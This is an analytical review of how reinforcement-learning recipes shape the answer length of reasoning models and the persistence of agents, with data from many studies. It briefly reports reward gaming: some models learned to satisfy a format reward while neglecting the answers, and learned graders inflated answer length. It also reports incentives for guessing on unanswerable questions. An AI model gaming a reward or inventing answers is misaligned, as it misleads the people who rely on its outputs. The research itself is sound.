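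*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown arithmetic puzzles. With GRPO, correct answers got slightly longer, while wrong ones first got shorter and then much longer. With training only on correct answers, the lengths of both stayed similar. Learning from wrong answers therefore seems to affect length, although the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of GRPO's division by length. The GRPO model also solved 71% of the puzzles, compared with 54% for the model trained only on correct answers, so its remaining failures may have been on harder puzzles that take longer to work through.

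*R²PO* (2026) reports exact averages from a smaller comparison. Before training, correct answers averaged 212 tokens and wrong ones 281. After 100 steps of GRPO, correct answers still averaged 212, while wrong ones averaged 295. This 14-token increase is weak evidence, because the test used only 100 grade-school mathematics questions and only some of the answers were wrong.

The starting checkpoint affects how much the division matters. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, found that early in training, the standard deviation of response lengths for the same question was 110% of the mean for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 45% for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. GRPO was unstable on the Qwen3 base model, where wrong answers became much longer than correct ones, but stable on the distilled model. The toy model fits this result, since the original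 and corrected objectives would both shorten the responses if both wrong answers had 1,250 tokens instead of 500 and 2,000.

Other details of a recipe can make answers shorter instead. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the length bias as mild in GRPO but stronger in GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses instead of individual tokens. GSPO's clipping leaves correct answers with most of the influence on training, and dividing by response length favors the shorter correct answers, so responses shrink.

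In preliminary runs on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Nohara and colleagues found that response length and test accuracy both fell when they made many updates from each large batch of responses. With smaller batches and one update per batch, responses grew longer and accuracy remained stable.

You can't reliably tell from an algorithm's name whether it has the length bias. PPO's formula does not divide by response length, but Liu and colleagues found this division in all five PPO implementations they examined, including the code for Open-Reasoner-Zero. The same division can therefore lengthen wrong answers in models built on the same base, even when their developers reported different algorithms.

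### What happens when length enters the reward

Developers can also penalize length directly. Nohara and colleagues compared three methods:

- **RLOO-LP** reduces the reward for a correct answer according to its length relative to other correct answers to the same question. Wrong answers get no reward, whatever their length.
- **ALP** subtracts a penalty that grows with length and with the model's success rate on the question.
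- **DRPO** gives shorter correct answers more weight but still reinforces the long ones.

For a response y with a success rate of acc, ALP's reward is

$$R(y) = \mathbf{1}[y\text{ is correct}] - \beta\,|y|\,\max\left(\mathrm{acc}, \frac{1}{G}\right).$$

With β = 0.00001 and 16 responses per question, an 8,000-token answer loses 0.075 points if 15 responses are correct, but 0.005 points if only one is. The model can therefore use more tokens on a difficult question with little penalty.

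GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, so even a small length penalty can have a large effect. Suppose all the answers in a group are correct, and half earn 0.99 while the longer half earn 0.98. The standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if half the answers had been wrong. The model then learns to avoid the longer answers, even though they are correct. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) proposes calculating the advantage from quality alone, then giving a bonus to shorter answers that have a positive advantage. Length can then strengthen the reinforcement of a good answer but cannot make its advantage negative.

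Leaving long answers out of the update to encourage shorter ones can eventually make answers longer. Nohara and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each question and trained on only the eight shortest. In both models they tried, answers eventually became longer than with ordinary DAPO. They suggest this happened because the model never trained on long wrong answers, so those answers were never penalized. GRPO has a milder version of this problem because dividing by answer length reduces the penalty for long wrong answers.

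Some graders reward length without an explicit rule about it. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a learned reward for chat quality. With GRPO, the average answer on the Arena-Hard-Auto test doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With the reward rescaled according to relative length, the average was 1,178 tokens, and the test score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Correcting the token average would not be enough here, because the reward itself encouraged longer answers.

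### Where longer answers stop helping

To find the best response length, Nohara and colleagues trained models with length penalties of different strengths and compared them with models trained without a penalty. They started from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base. All the mathematics runs used the same 17,000 problems and a limit of about 16,000 tokens, which fewer than 10% of responses exceeded at the start. They tested all five objectives on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, but only DAPO and ALP on the other two models.

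The distilled model's accuracy on all four mathematics tests rose with answer length at first, then leveled off or fell. After training on code, the model showed the same pattern on two programming tests. Qwen3-4B-Base trained with ALP, a length penalty, reached 24.7% on AIME 2024 with about 6,600 tokens per answer, compared with 19.5% and more than 12,000 tokens without a penalty.

The peak was less clear elsewhere. Qwen3-1.7B did about as well or slightly better without a penalty than with the best one. On AIME 2025, accuracy kept rising with length for both Qwen3 models, from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base. AIME 2025 was the hardest test, so even the longest answers may not have reached the point where extra reasoning stops helping.

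The five-point difference on AIME 2024 is unlikely to come from random sampling of answers, because the researchers sampled 64 per question. It may still partly reflect chance in training, because they chose the best of several ALP settings after seeing the results and compared it with only one setting without a penalty.

Longer answers were less consistent, even when the models could solve more of the problems. Nohara and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and checked whether the most common one was correct. This *mode accuracy* usually kept rising with length after ordinary accuracy had stopped improving. Suppose a model with medium-length answers gets a question right in 60 of 64 attempts, while one with longer answers gets it right in 40. The most common answer is correct for both models, but ordinary accuracy falls from 94% to 63%. The best reasoning length may therefore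 be longer for someone who samples many answers and takes the most common one than for someone who asks once.

### Hard questions lengthen easy answers

Mathematical training often doesn't reward shorter answers to easy problems. If the reward depends only on correctness and every sampled response to a problem is correct, all the responses have an advantage of zero, whatever their length. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) sampled eight responses to each problem in DeepScaleR's training set, and only 46.9% of the problems had both correct and wrong answers. On the rest, a reward for correctness alone had no direct effect on length, though training on other problems can still change these answers by changing the shared weights.

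*Anti-Length Shift* (2026) measured answer length on questions the model already answered correctly every time. Both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning made those answers longer. During reinforcement learning, words associated with reasoning became more common on both easy and hard questions, with a larger increase on hard ones. The paper suggests that training on hard questions makes the model use such words more often in general, and each one can start another stretch of unnecessary reasoning.

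*Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model, reports the same drift on questions the model answered correctly at the first attempt. It attributes the drift to a token-level objective that gives long responses more credit. But such an objective also penalizes long failures more, so it favors long answers only if successful answers tend to be longer than failed ones. Hard questions could produce that pattern if they are difficult to solve briefly.

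The choice of training questions can make responses lengthen much faster. In *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), one recipe stopped using questions the model had already solved completely. As the remaining questions became harder, a 7-billion-parameter model's responses lengthened sharply and often approached the length limit. Some of this increase may only reflect the harder questions, since the lengths come from the training batches and not a fixed set of questions. The base model also matters, as the SimpleRL-Zoo runs showed.

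### What a length cap teaches

A token limit discourages long answers indirectly, because unfinished answers usually receive no reward. In *PAEC* (2026), the limit was 3,072 tokens. Many responses exceeded it at the start of training, but few did later. Plesner and colleagues found that Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B wrote shorter answers as they were trained on programming. The researchers suggest that the token limit may have encouraged this, but they did not measure how many answers were cut off.

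Average response length can fall even as finished answers get longer, if fewer responses are cut off at the token cap. Suppose 10% of responses reach a cap of 16,000 tokens and the rest average 4,000, so the mean is 5,200. If every response finishes after training and the average is 4,800 tokens, the mean has fallen by 8% while finished answers have grown by 20%.

A cap on answer length can also make a model seem to reason better when it is only finishing more of its answers within the cap. Mu and colleagues trained two distilled models with a limit of 8,192 tokens and tested them with limits of 32,768 and 8,192. The table gives the models' accuracy on AIME 2024, in percent.

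| Starting checkpoint | Training | 32,768-token test limit | 8,192-token test limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Before | 28.8 | 19.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | After | 36.4 | 32.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Before | 55.3 | 39.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | After | 54.4 | 51.7 |

The 7B model appears to gain 12 points under the short limit but loses about a point under the long one. Training evidently taught it to finish sooner without making it better at these problems when the limit was long enough. The 1.5B model improved under both limits, but more under the short one.

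Mu and colleagues also tried to shorten the answers of DeepScaleR. DeepScaleR's developers had trained it from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, raising the length cap in three stages, from 8,192 to 24,576 tokens. Mu and colleagues continued training with a lower cap, either alone or with a *relative length reward*, which favors shorter correct answers on questions the model usually gets right. The results below come from the same evaluation with a 32,768-token limit. The averages cover AIME 2024, AMC 2023, MATH-500 and OlympiadBench.

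| Further training | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 9,588 | 62.8% | 6,057 |
| Cap of 8,192 | 40.2% | 9,022 | 62.7% | 5,719 |
| Cap of 4,096 | 40.1% | 8,821 | 62.6% | 5,597 |
| Cap of 4,096 and relative length reward | 39.9% | 8,525 | 60.8% | 4,839 |

Even the 4,096-token cap reduced the average length by only 7.6%. A likely reason is that a cap provides no training signal when every attempt at a hard problem exceeds it or every attempt at an easy one succeeds. The relative length reward, which favors shorter correct answers to easy questions, reduced the average by 20%. Most of the resulting accuracy loss was on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where answers also shrank the most in proportion to their length.

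### Prompts and answer formats

The training prompt can also affect length, but less reliably than its wording suggests. In *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Taveekitworachai, Manakul and colleagues (2025) trained five copies of Qwen2.5-7B on the same mathematics problems, each with a different prompt. The prompts asked the model to reason before answering, make a plan, write code, recall relevant knowledge, or use examples that didn't exist.

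The table covers four tests: AIME 2024, AMC, MATH-500 and the science test GPQA-Diamond. Without any of these prompts, the untrained model scored 32.6% and used 1,036 tokens.

| Prompt | Tokens before training | Tokens after training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 1,305 | 1,039 | 41.2% |
| Planning | 846 | 962 | 39.7% |
| Code | 691 | 919 | 38.8% |
| Knowledge | 990 | 1,078 | 36.7% |
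| Nonexistent examples | 1,219 | 774 | 41.3% |

Training shortened the answers that had started out longest and lengthened the rest. The gap between the longest and shortest averages shrank from 614 tokens to 304. During training, all five models' answers shrank at first and then gradually grew. The choice of prompt seems to have affected length less after training than before.

The model trained with nonexistent examples had the shortest average answer and the highest accuracy, but this is weaker evidence that the prompt caused these results than it seems. About 85% of the difference in average length between it and the reasoning model comes from the 30 AIME questions, so a few very long answers could account for it. On MATH-500, its answers were longer than the reasoning model's (686 tokens versus 612). The researchers also changed the format reward to match each prompt, so the prompt was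 not the only difference.

That format reward made up half of the total. With the planning prompt, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1-8B both learned to produce the required format and neglected the answer. The Qwen model's scores on AIME, AMC and MATH-500 fell to zero.

A template can also lower a model's scores before training begins. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 33.1% on five tests without a template but 7.9% with R1's template. After training on suitable questions, it reached about 40% with or without the template. Much of the gain with R1's template therefore came from recovering an ability the model already had.

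Answer formats can cause a similar mismatch. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, trained Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO's usual instruction to put the result after the word "Answer:". The team reports that reasoning was more stable when the prompt asked for a boxed answer, the format the base model already tended to use.

Mismatches in answer format can also greatly lower test scores. *Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation* compares Qwen3's published MATH-500 scores with results from a parser that looks for "Answer:", and finds gaps of 20 to more than 40 points. It suggests that the parser misses correct answers because the models put them in boxes. If a training grader made the same mistake, the model would have to learn the expected format before the reward could reliably improve its reasoning.

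### Useful reasoning, repetition and text after the answer

Some extra tokens come after the reasoning has ended. *Ring-Zero* compared two format rules. The looser one required tags around the reasoning but did not specify where the response should end, and length increased rapidly while reward stayed flat. The stricter rule also required tags around the answer and nothing after them, which prevented the model from adding meaningless text at the end.

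Other long answers never finish. Mu and colleagues cite DeepScaleR's developers, who observed that most responses over the length limit were wrong or repeated themselves endlessly. Nohara and colleagues doubled their test limit to about 64,000 tokens, but most of the answers that had exceeded the old limit exceeded the new one too. Accuracy still peaked at an intermediate length, so cutting answers off does not explain why the longest-reasoning models did worse.

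Even finished reasoning can be long because it went wrong early. *Re²* (2026) sampled 128 responses to each problem and found that longer ones were less accurate, even among responses to the same problem. When it cut wrong responses short at various points and had the model continue from there, the model rarely recovered from misguided early reasoning. This result is compatible with the finding that models trained to reason at greater length can be more accurate, because that finding compares different models, while *Re²* compared responses from the same model.

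Self-checking can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one, which Qwen Pilot calls an "Oops moment". In one case, Qwen2.5-32B had found the right answer but double-checked it, added constraints that were not in the problem, and changed its answer to 15. Counting reflective phrases would not distinguish this from a check that caught a real mistake. Comparing the model's answer before and after each check would show which checks help.

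## Why some recipes produce models that keep trying

An agent can keep working across many actions, even when repeated tool calls fail. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in AppWorld with an algorithm called LOOP and measured how often the model gave up after a failed call. The figure fell from 0.23 before training to 0.076 afterwards.

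### Three behaviors that look like persistence

People call models persistent or stubborn for several reasons, and a recipe can change one of these behaviors without changing the others:

- **Retrying** means acting again after a failure. For example, an agent gets an error from a music app, reads it and sends a corrected request. Researchers count further attempts, identical repeated actions, or tasks the agent abandons after a failed call.
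- **Answering the unanswerable** means giving an answer when none exists. For example, a model calculates when a train arrives although the question never states its speed. Researchers measure how often the model declines such questions. They also need to know how often it declines ordinary ones, because a model that declined everything would look perfect on the first measure.
- **Rigidity** means using a familiar method although the instructions rule it out. Researchers change a well-known problem so that the usual solution gives a wrong answer, then count how often the model follows it anyway.

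Retrying is persistence in the sense of continuing after a failure, but inventing an answer or ignoring an instruction is not, because a model can do either in a single short response.

### What another attempt is worth

Suppose an agent has failed at a task and can either stop or try again. Stopping earns s, success earns 1, each attempt costs c, and the next attempt succeeds with probability p. If that attempt fails, the agent can still stop and earn s. One more attempt is worthwhile when

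$$p + (1-p)s - c > s, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p(1-s) > c.$$

If stopping and failing both earn a reward of 0 and extra attempts carry no penalty, a model with any chance of success raises its expected reward by trying again. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the probability that at least one of ten more attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

A penalty of 0.03 points per attempt gives the agent a reason to stop. If its chances of success on successive attempts are 16%, 8%, 4% and 2%, it should stop after three. Partial credit should make it stop sooner. If it already has 0.5 points for a half-finished task, success would add only 0.5 more, so an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 6%, and the agent should stop after two. Cursor's effort penalty works similarly, but the amount deducted shrinks with each step.

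A model doesn't need to calculate any of this, because GRPO can produce the same preference through the advantages. Suppose two of eight responses stop at the first error and six retry, and two of those six succeed. Each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58, as in the earlier example. The average for the responses that retried is

$$\frac{2 \times 1.73 - 4 \times 0.58}{6} \approx +0.19,$$

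compared with −0.58 for those that stopped. Training therefore favors retrying, even though most of the retries failed. If all six had failed, the group would have taught the model nothing about stopping. An outcome reward can only encourage retrying on tasks where the model sometimes succeeds that way within the turn limit.

### Giving up less often in AppWorld

LOOP is close to GRPO. It compares each attempt with the average of the other attempts at the same task, but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The agent writes Python code to call the apps, then reads the output or error message before its next turn. It had up to 40 turns per task in training and 50 in testing. The reward was the share of the task's unit tests that passed, so the agent could earn some reward without finishing the task.

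This reward should produce a drop like the one from 0.23 to 0.076 if retries sometimes succeed. But the agent may also have become better at choosing its next call, which would make another attempt more worthwhile. The number per task can also fall because fewer calls fail. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 failed calls in 1,000 tasks and gives up after 230 of them. If training reduces the failed calls to 330 and the agent gives up after 76, the number per task falls by two-thirds, but the agent is just as likely as before to give up after any given failure. Distinguishing greater persistence from fewer errors requires the rate per failed call.

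The figures also compare one trained model with its own starting checkpoint, so they can't show whether LOOP encourages retrying more than another recipe would. Other groups have trained Qwen2.5-32B for the same benchmark. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) lists success rates on AppWorld's normal tasks of 72.6% for both LOOP and GVPO, 72.0% for SAGE and 66.2% for SALT. On the challenge tasks, the rates range from 36.8% for SALT to 50.1% for SAGE. These rates come from a leaderboard or the original papers and measure only success. A lower rate could mean that an agent gives up early, repeats itself until its turns run out, or finishes confidently with the wrong result.

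### The same algorithms on Qwen2.5 and Qwen3

*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* also measures how often models succeed, not how often they give up, but it does compare algorithms on the same base model. It focuses on *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy matters for retrying because an agent usually needs to try something different after a failure. Suppose a model has four possible responses to an error message. If each has a probability of 25%, two independent choices will match 25% of the time. If one has a probability of 97%, they will match 94% of the time, so the agent may retry many times without trying anything different.

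The study trained Qwen2.5-32B and two Qwen3 models on 90 AppWorld tasks, with up to 30 turns per task in training and 50 in testing. LOOP and GRPO made repeated updates from each batch, while RLOO, which compares attempts the same way LOOP does, made only one. The table shows the percentage of challenge tasks the trained models completed, based on three seeds per algorithm.

| Algorithm | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-32B |
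|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 32 | 61 | 47 |
| LOOP | 19 | 45 | 50 |
| DAPO | 28 | 52 | 50 |

On the Qwen3 models, LOOP quickly lost entropy and finished well behind RLOO. On Qwen2.5-32B, RLOO lost entropy instead, and LOOP finished three points ahead. That lead is small, and the Qwen2.5-32B figures are the best averages on the test tasks themselves, whereas the study chose the Qwen3 checkpoints on separate tasks. The reversal in entropy is more convincing, and it shows that an algorithm can narrow one model's choices much more than another's.

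A possible reason is that entropy falls when the actions a model already prefers earn rewards. Those preferences depend on the starting checkpoint. Before training, Qwen2.5-32B completed close to 40% of the normal tasks, while the Qwen3 models completed under 10%. The study attributes Qwen3's low start to very long reasoning that interfered with the task. Running out of context before finishing is a different problem from giving up, but the same reward may correct both.

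Earlier training also affects how much a model learns later. Qwen3-8B learned much less on AppWorld after training on AIME problems with GRPO than a model first trained with DAPO. Implementation details can matter as much as the algorithm. Qwen3-8B's entropy under DAPO rose instead of collapsing when the researchers used a more precise number format and corrected how the software rounded probabilities. Claims that one algorithm makes agents explore more than another should therefore specify the base model and software setup.

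### What the turn limit allows a model to learn

A turn limit determines which kinds of persistence can earn a reward. If a task takes 20 turns and the limit is 15, even perfect retries earn nothing. In *Elastic Horizon*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B with GRPO under different turn limits, using AppWorld and BFCL, a test of whether a model calls the right functions over several turns. An attempt that reached the limit without finishing the task earned 0.

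The table gives average success rates in percent over eight attempts at each task. The adjustable limit is the researchers' own method.

| Base model | Training limit | AppWorld | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15 turns | 21.5 | 66.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50 turns | 31.1 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Adjustable | 39.5 | 71.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15 turns | 56.6 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50 turns | 65.8 | 64.1 |
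| Qwen2.5-14B | Adjustable | 77.9 | 73.6 |

The longer turn limit helped both models on AppWorld, where tasks often involve several apps, but hurt both on BFCL, where the 7B model's training was also unstable. In a wider comparison of fixed limits, the 7B model's AppWorld reward, based on the best of eight attempts, rose from about 17% with 10 turns to about 60% with 30. It stayed level up to 60 turns, while training required more and more resources.

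Zhang and colleagues attribute the BFCL loss to exceeding the useful number of turns. Their wider comparison doesn't fully support this, because BFCL performance is on the same plateau at every limit from 20 to 50 turns. An unstable run could explain the low 7B score even if 50 turns does no general harm. The eight attempts don't measure variation between training runs.

The adjustable limit follows the length of the model's successful attempts. After each step, the method finds the number of turns within which 90% of recent successes finished, adds 10, and moves the limit a tenth of the way toward the result. If the limit is 50 and 90% of successes took 18 turns or fewer, the target is 28 and the next limit is

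$$0.9 \times 50 + 0.1 \times 28 = 47.8.$$

This method scored highest in every column, but the table compares it only with fixed limits of 15 and 50 turns. A fixed limit of about 30 turns, near the start of the AppWorld plateau, would be a stronger baseline.

A model can benefit from more turns in use than it was allowed in training. *Explore More, Drift Less* trained Qwen3-14B with a moderate turn limit and then raised the limit at test time. The extra turns helped most on the hardest tasks and on apps the model had not seen in training. This suggests that a model can learn in short episodes to recover from failures and then do the same in longer ones.

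### Search agents and the number of tool calls

Each time a query returns nothing useful, a search agent has to decide whether to keep searching. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes several ways of training agents to use tools. Search-R1 trains a model through several rounds of searching and leaves the retrieved text out of the update, so the model learns only from its own words. ToRL applies reinforcement learning directly to a base model to teach it to use computational tools. ReTool starts with supervised fine-tuning on synthetic examples of reasoning with code and then rewards success.

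Even if the models from these projects shared a base, comparing how often they call tools would not show which recipe encourages persistence. ReTool's examples could already have taught its model how often to call a tool, and the tasks, tools and turn limits could also affect the count. Search-R1's multiple rounds show that its recipe permits repeated searching, but they don't show that its reward leads to more searching than another reward would.

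Allowing a model more calls doesn't guarantee better results either. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an agent that alternated between reasoning and tool use stopped improving at a budget of 100 calls and didn't use a larger one. They also cite training runs in which a large turn limit led to redundant reasoning and unproductive actions, particularly early in training. At that stage a model rarely succeeds, so most of its extra turns go to attempts that earn no reward.

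### Repeating an action that has already failed

A stuck agent can look persistent if only its attempts are counted. *DeLoop* (2026) therefore measures an agent's loop rate, which is how often it repeats an action and gets the same result. On CodeGym, a set of tasks for agents, Qwen3-8B had a loop rate of 29.0% when its full history was available. Replacing the history with a summary raised the rate to 57.3%, with no change to the model's weights. A summary may leave out the fact that an action has already failed, so the agent tries it again. Better handling of the history didn't completely eliminate the problem.

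The researchers then used pairs of actions from the model's own attempts to train it to prefer the later action that broke a loop over the action that repeated it. The loop rate fell from 57.3% to 6.1%. The model needed about a third as many steps per task and succeeded about as often as before. The same training raised the success rates of models with 14 and 32 billion parameters by about seven percentage points.

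Most of the 8B model's original steps were evidently unnecessary, and counting actions alone would have made the improvement look like a large loss of persistence. The reward in LOOP's AppWorld training doesn't distinguish necessary steps from unnecessary ones, since a repeated call doesn't lower the reward unless it uses up the remaining turns or spoils the result.

### Answering questions that have no answer

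A model that hasn't solved a problem can try again or decline to answer. With the usual reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while declining earns nothing. If every training problem has an answer, training never rewards the model for recognizing one that has no answer.

Developers can change this by adding unanswerable problems and rewarding the model for declining them. Suppose the model sees a probability u that a question has no answer, and a probability p that its guess would be right if there is one. Declining earns u and guessing earns (1 − u)p, so declining is better when

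$$p < \frac{u}{1-u}.$$

If a tenth of the problems are unanswerable and the model can't tell which, it should decline every problem that it would solve less than 0.1/0.9, or about 11%, of the time, including difficult problems that do have answers. The better it recognizes missing information, the fewer answerable problems it has to decline. A penalty for wrong answers has a similar effect even when every problem is answerable. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 0.25 and declining earns 0, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 0.25/1.25, or 20%.

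Tu and colleagues found that models left fewer factual questions unanswered, but this is only weak evidence for the incentive, because training models only to imitate R1 produced a similar drop. Their questions also had answers, even if the models didn't know them, and guessing a forgotten date is different from failing to notice that a problem lacks a necessary number.

Researchers could measure how each recipe affects a model's behavior on unanswerable questions by removing one essential fact from each of a set of solvable problems, then testing the starting checkpoint and every trained model on both versions. They could then add some of the incomplete problems to one training run, leaving the rest of the recipe unchanged, to see whether the change in incentives restores the habit of declining to answer and how many solvable problems the model no longer solves as a result.

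### Using a familiar method against instructions

A model can miss a false premise in a question because it recognizes the rest of the problem. One puzzle describes 12 coins and a rumor that one is heavier, then states that all the coins are identical and asks which is heavier. None is, but a model may start planning weighings as it would for the classic version. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) collects 80 such puzzles, based on ten ideas, and 84 altered mathematics problems.

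For the mathematics problems, one OpenAI model proposed unusual changes to questions from AIME and MATH-500, a second removed invalid ones, and a person checked the rest. Of 1,100 proposals, 34 AIME problems and 50 MATH-500 problems remained. The researchers used two measures to distinguish rigidity from a simple misunderstanding:

- **Accuracy when the model notices the conditions.** A judge model reads the first 15 paragraphs of a response and decides whether it takes the altered conditions into account. The measure is the share of correct answers among the responses that do.
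- **Contamination ratio.** A program compares each paragraph with the solutions to the original and the altered problem. If 11 of 20 paragraphs are closer to the original solution, the ratio is 55%. (This has nothing to do with test questions leaking into pretraining data.)

Accuracy changed little until the contamination ratio reached about 40%, then fell sharply. In responses that ended with a wrong answer, the ratio rose as the reasoning went on, so the models were drifting back to the familiar solution.

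The researchers also compared five models built on Qwen2.5-7B. Open-Reasoner-Zero learned from a simple reward for correct answers. Satori learned when to reflect on its earlier steps. Absolute Zero Reasoner proposed and solved its own tasks, using code to check its work. RM-R1 was rewarded for agreeing with human preferences, and Eurus-PRIME's reward also scored intermediate steps. The table gives accuracy in percent on the altered problems. "Noticed" counts only the responses that took the conditions into account.

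| Model | AIME, all | AIME, noticed | MATH-500, all | MATH-500, noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 51.5 | 63.0 | 38.0 | 55.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 43.0 | 47.5 | 40.5 | 50.9 |
| Satori-7B | 4.9 | 53.3 | 37.3 | 49.5 |
| Absolute Zero Reasoner | 33.5 | 49.9 | 22.6 | 37.3 |
| RM-R1 | 44.3 | 54.8 | 26.5 | 36.8 |
| Eurus-PRIME | 40.4 | 59.2 | 42.4 | 57.3 |

All five models did worse than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the AIME problems. On the MATH-500 problems, Eurus-PRIME did slightly better on both measures. Jang and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning may make rigidity worse, but say they can't identify which part of it is responsible.

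The "noticed" measure can make an improvement look like a decline. On the MATH-500 problems, Open-Reasoner-Zero noticed the conditions in 74.1% of responses, compared with 67.5% for the instruction-tuned model, and got more answers right overall, but its "noticed" accuracy was lower. If the extra responses in which it noticed them came from harder problems, they would lower this average even if the model was no more rigid. Satori's 4.9% on AIME probably reflects a fault in the test, because the judge found that Satori noticed the conditions in 5.7% of the AIME responses but 75% of the MATH-500 ones.

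The small test adds uncertainty. The largest reliable-looking gap for Open-Reasoner-Zero is 15 points on AIME, with stated margins of 7 to 8 points on each score. For 34 questions, margins of that size are about one standard error, so the gap is only about 1.4 times its standard error if the two scores are independent. Some reference answers are also wrong. Of the six altered mathematics problems printed in the paper, one has a reference answer that accepts a solution that makes a denominator zero. Another asks for the least value of a sum that has none, because one term can get arbitrarily close to 1 but must stay above it, so a model that correctly declined to answer would be marked wrong.

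This comparison uses one test for several recipes, but the recipes differ in their data, algorithms and rewards. They also don't all start from the instruction-tuned model. Hochlehnert and colleagues list Open-Reasoner-Zero as a descendant of the plain base model, so part of its gap may come from its lack of instruction tuning.

The clearest gap is between two modes of a single model, Qwen3-32B, which can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning using the same weights. On the altered puzzles, its overall accuracy was 67.7% without the reasoning and 37.2% with it. Whatever training taught the model about puzzles was available in both modes, so the long reasoning itself seems to bring out the familiar solution.

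Cutting the reasoning short had a similar effect in mathematics. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-32B after 2,000 tokens and made it answer, its accuracy on the altered AIME problems rose from 29.6% to 51.5%. On the original AIME problems, the same limit lowered its accuracy from 72.8% to 28.7%. The extra reasoning that helped the model solve the original problems often led it away from the simpler answers to the altered ones.
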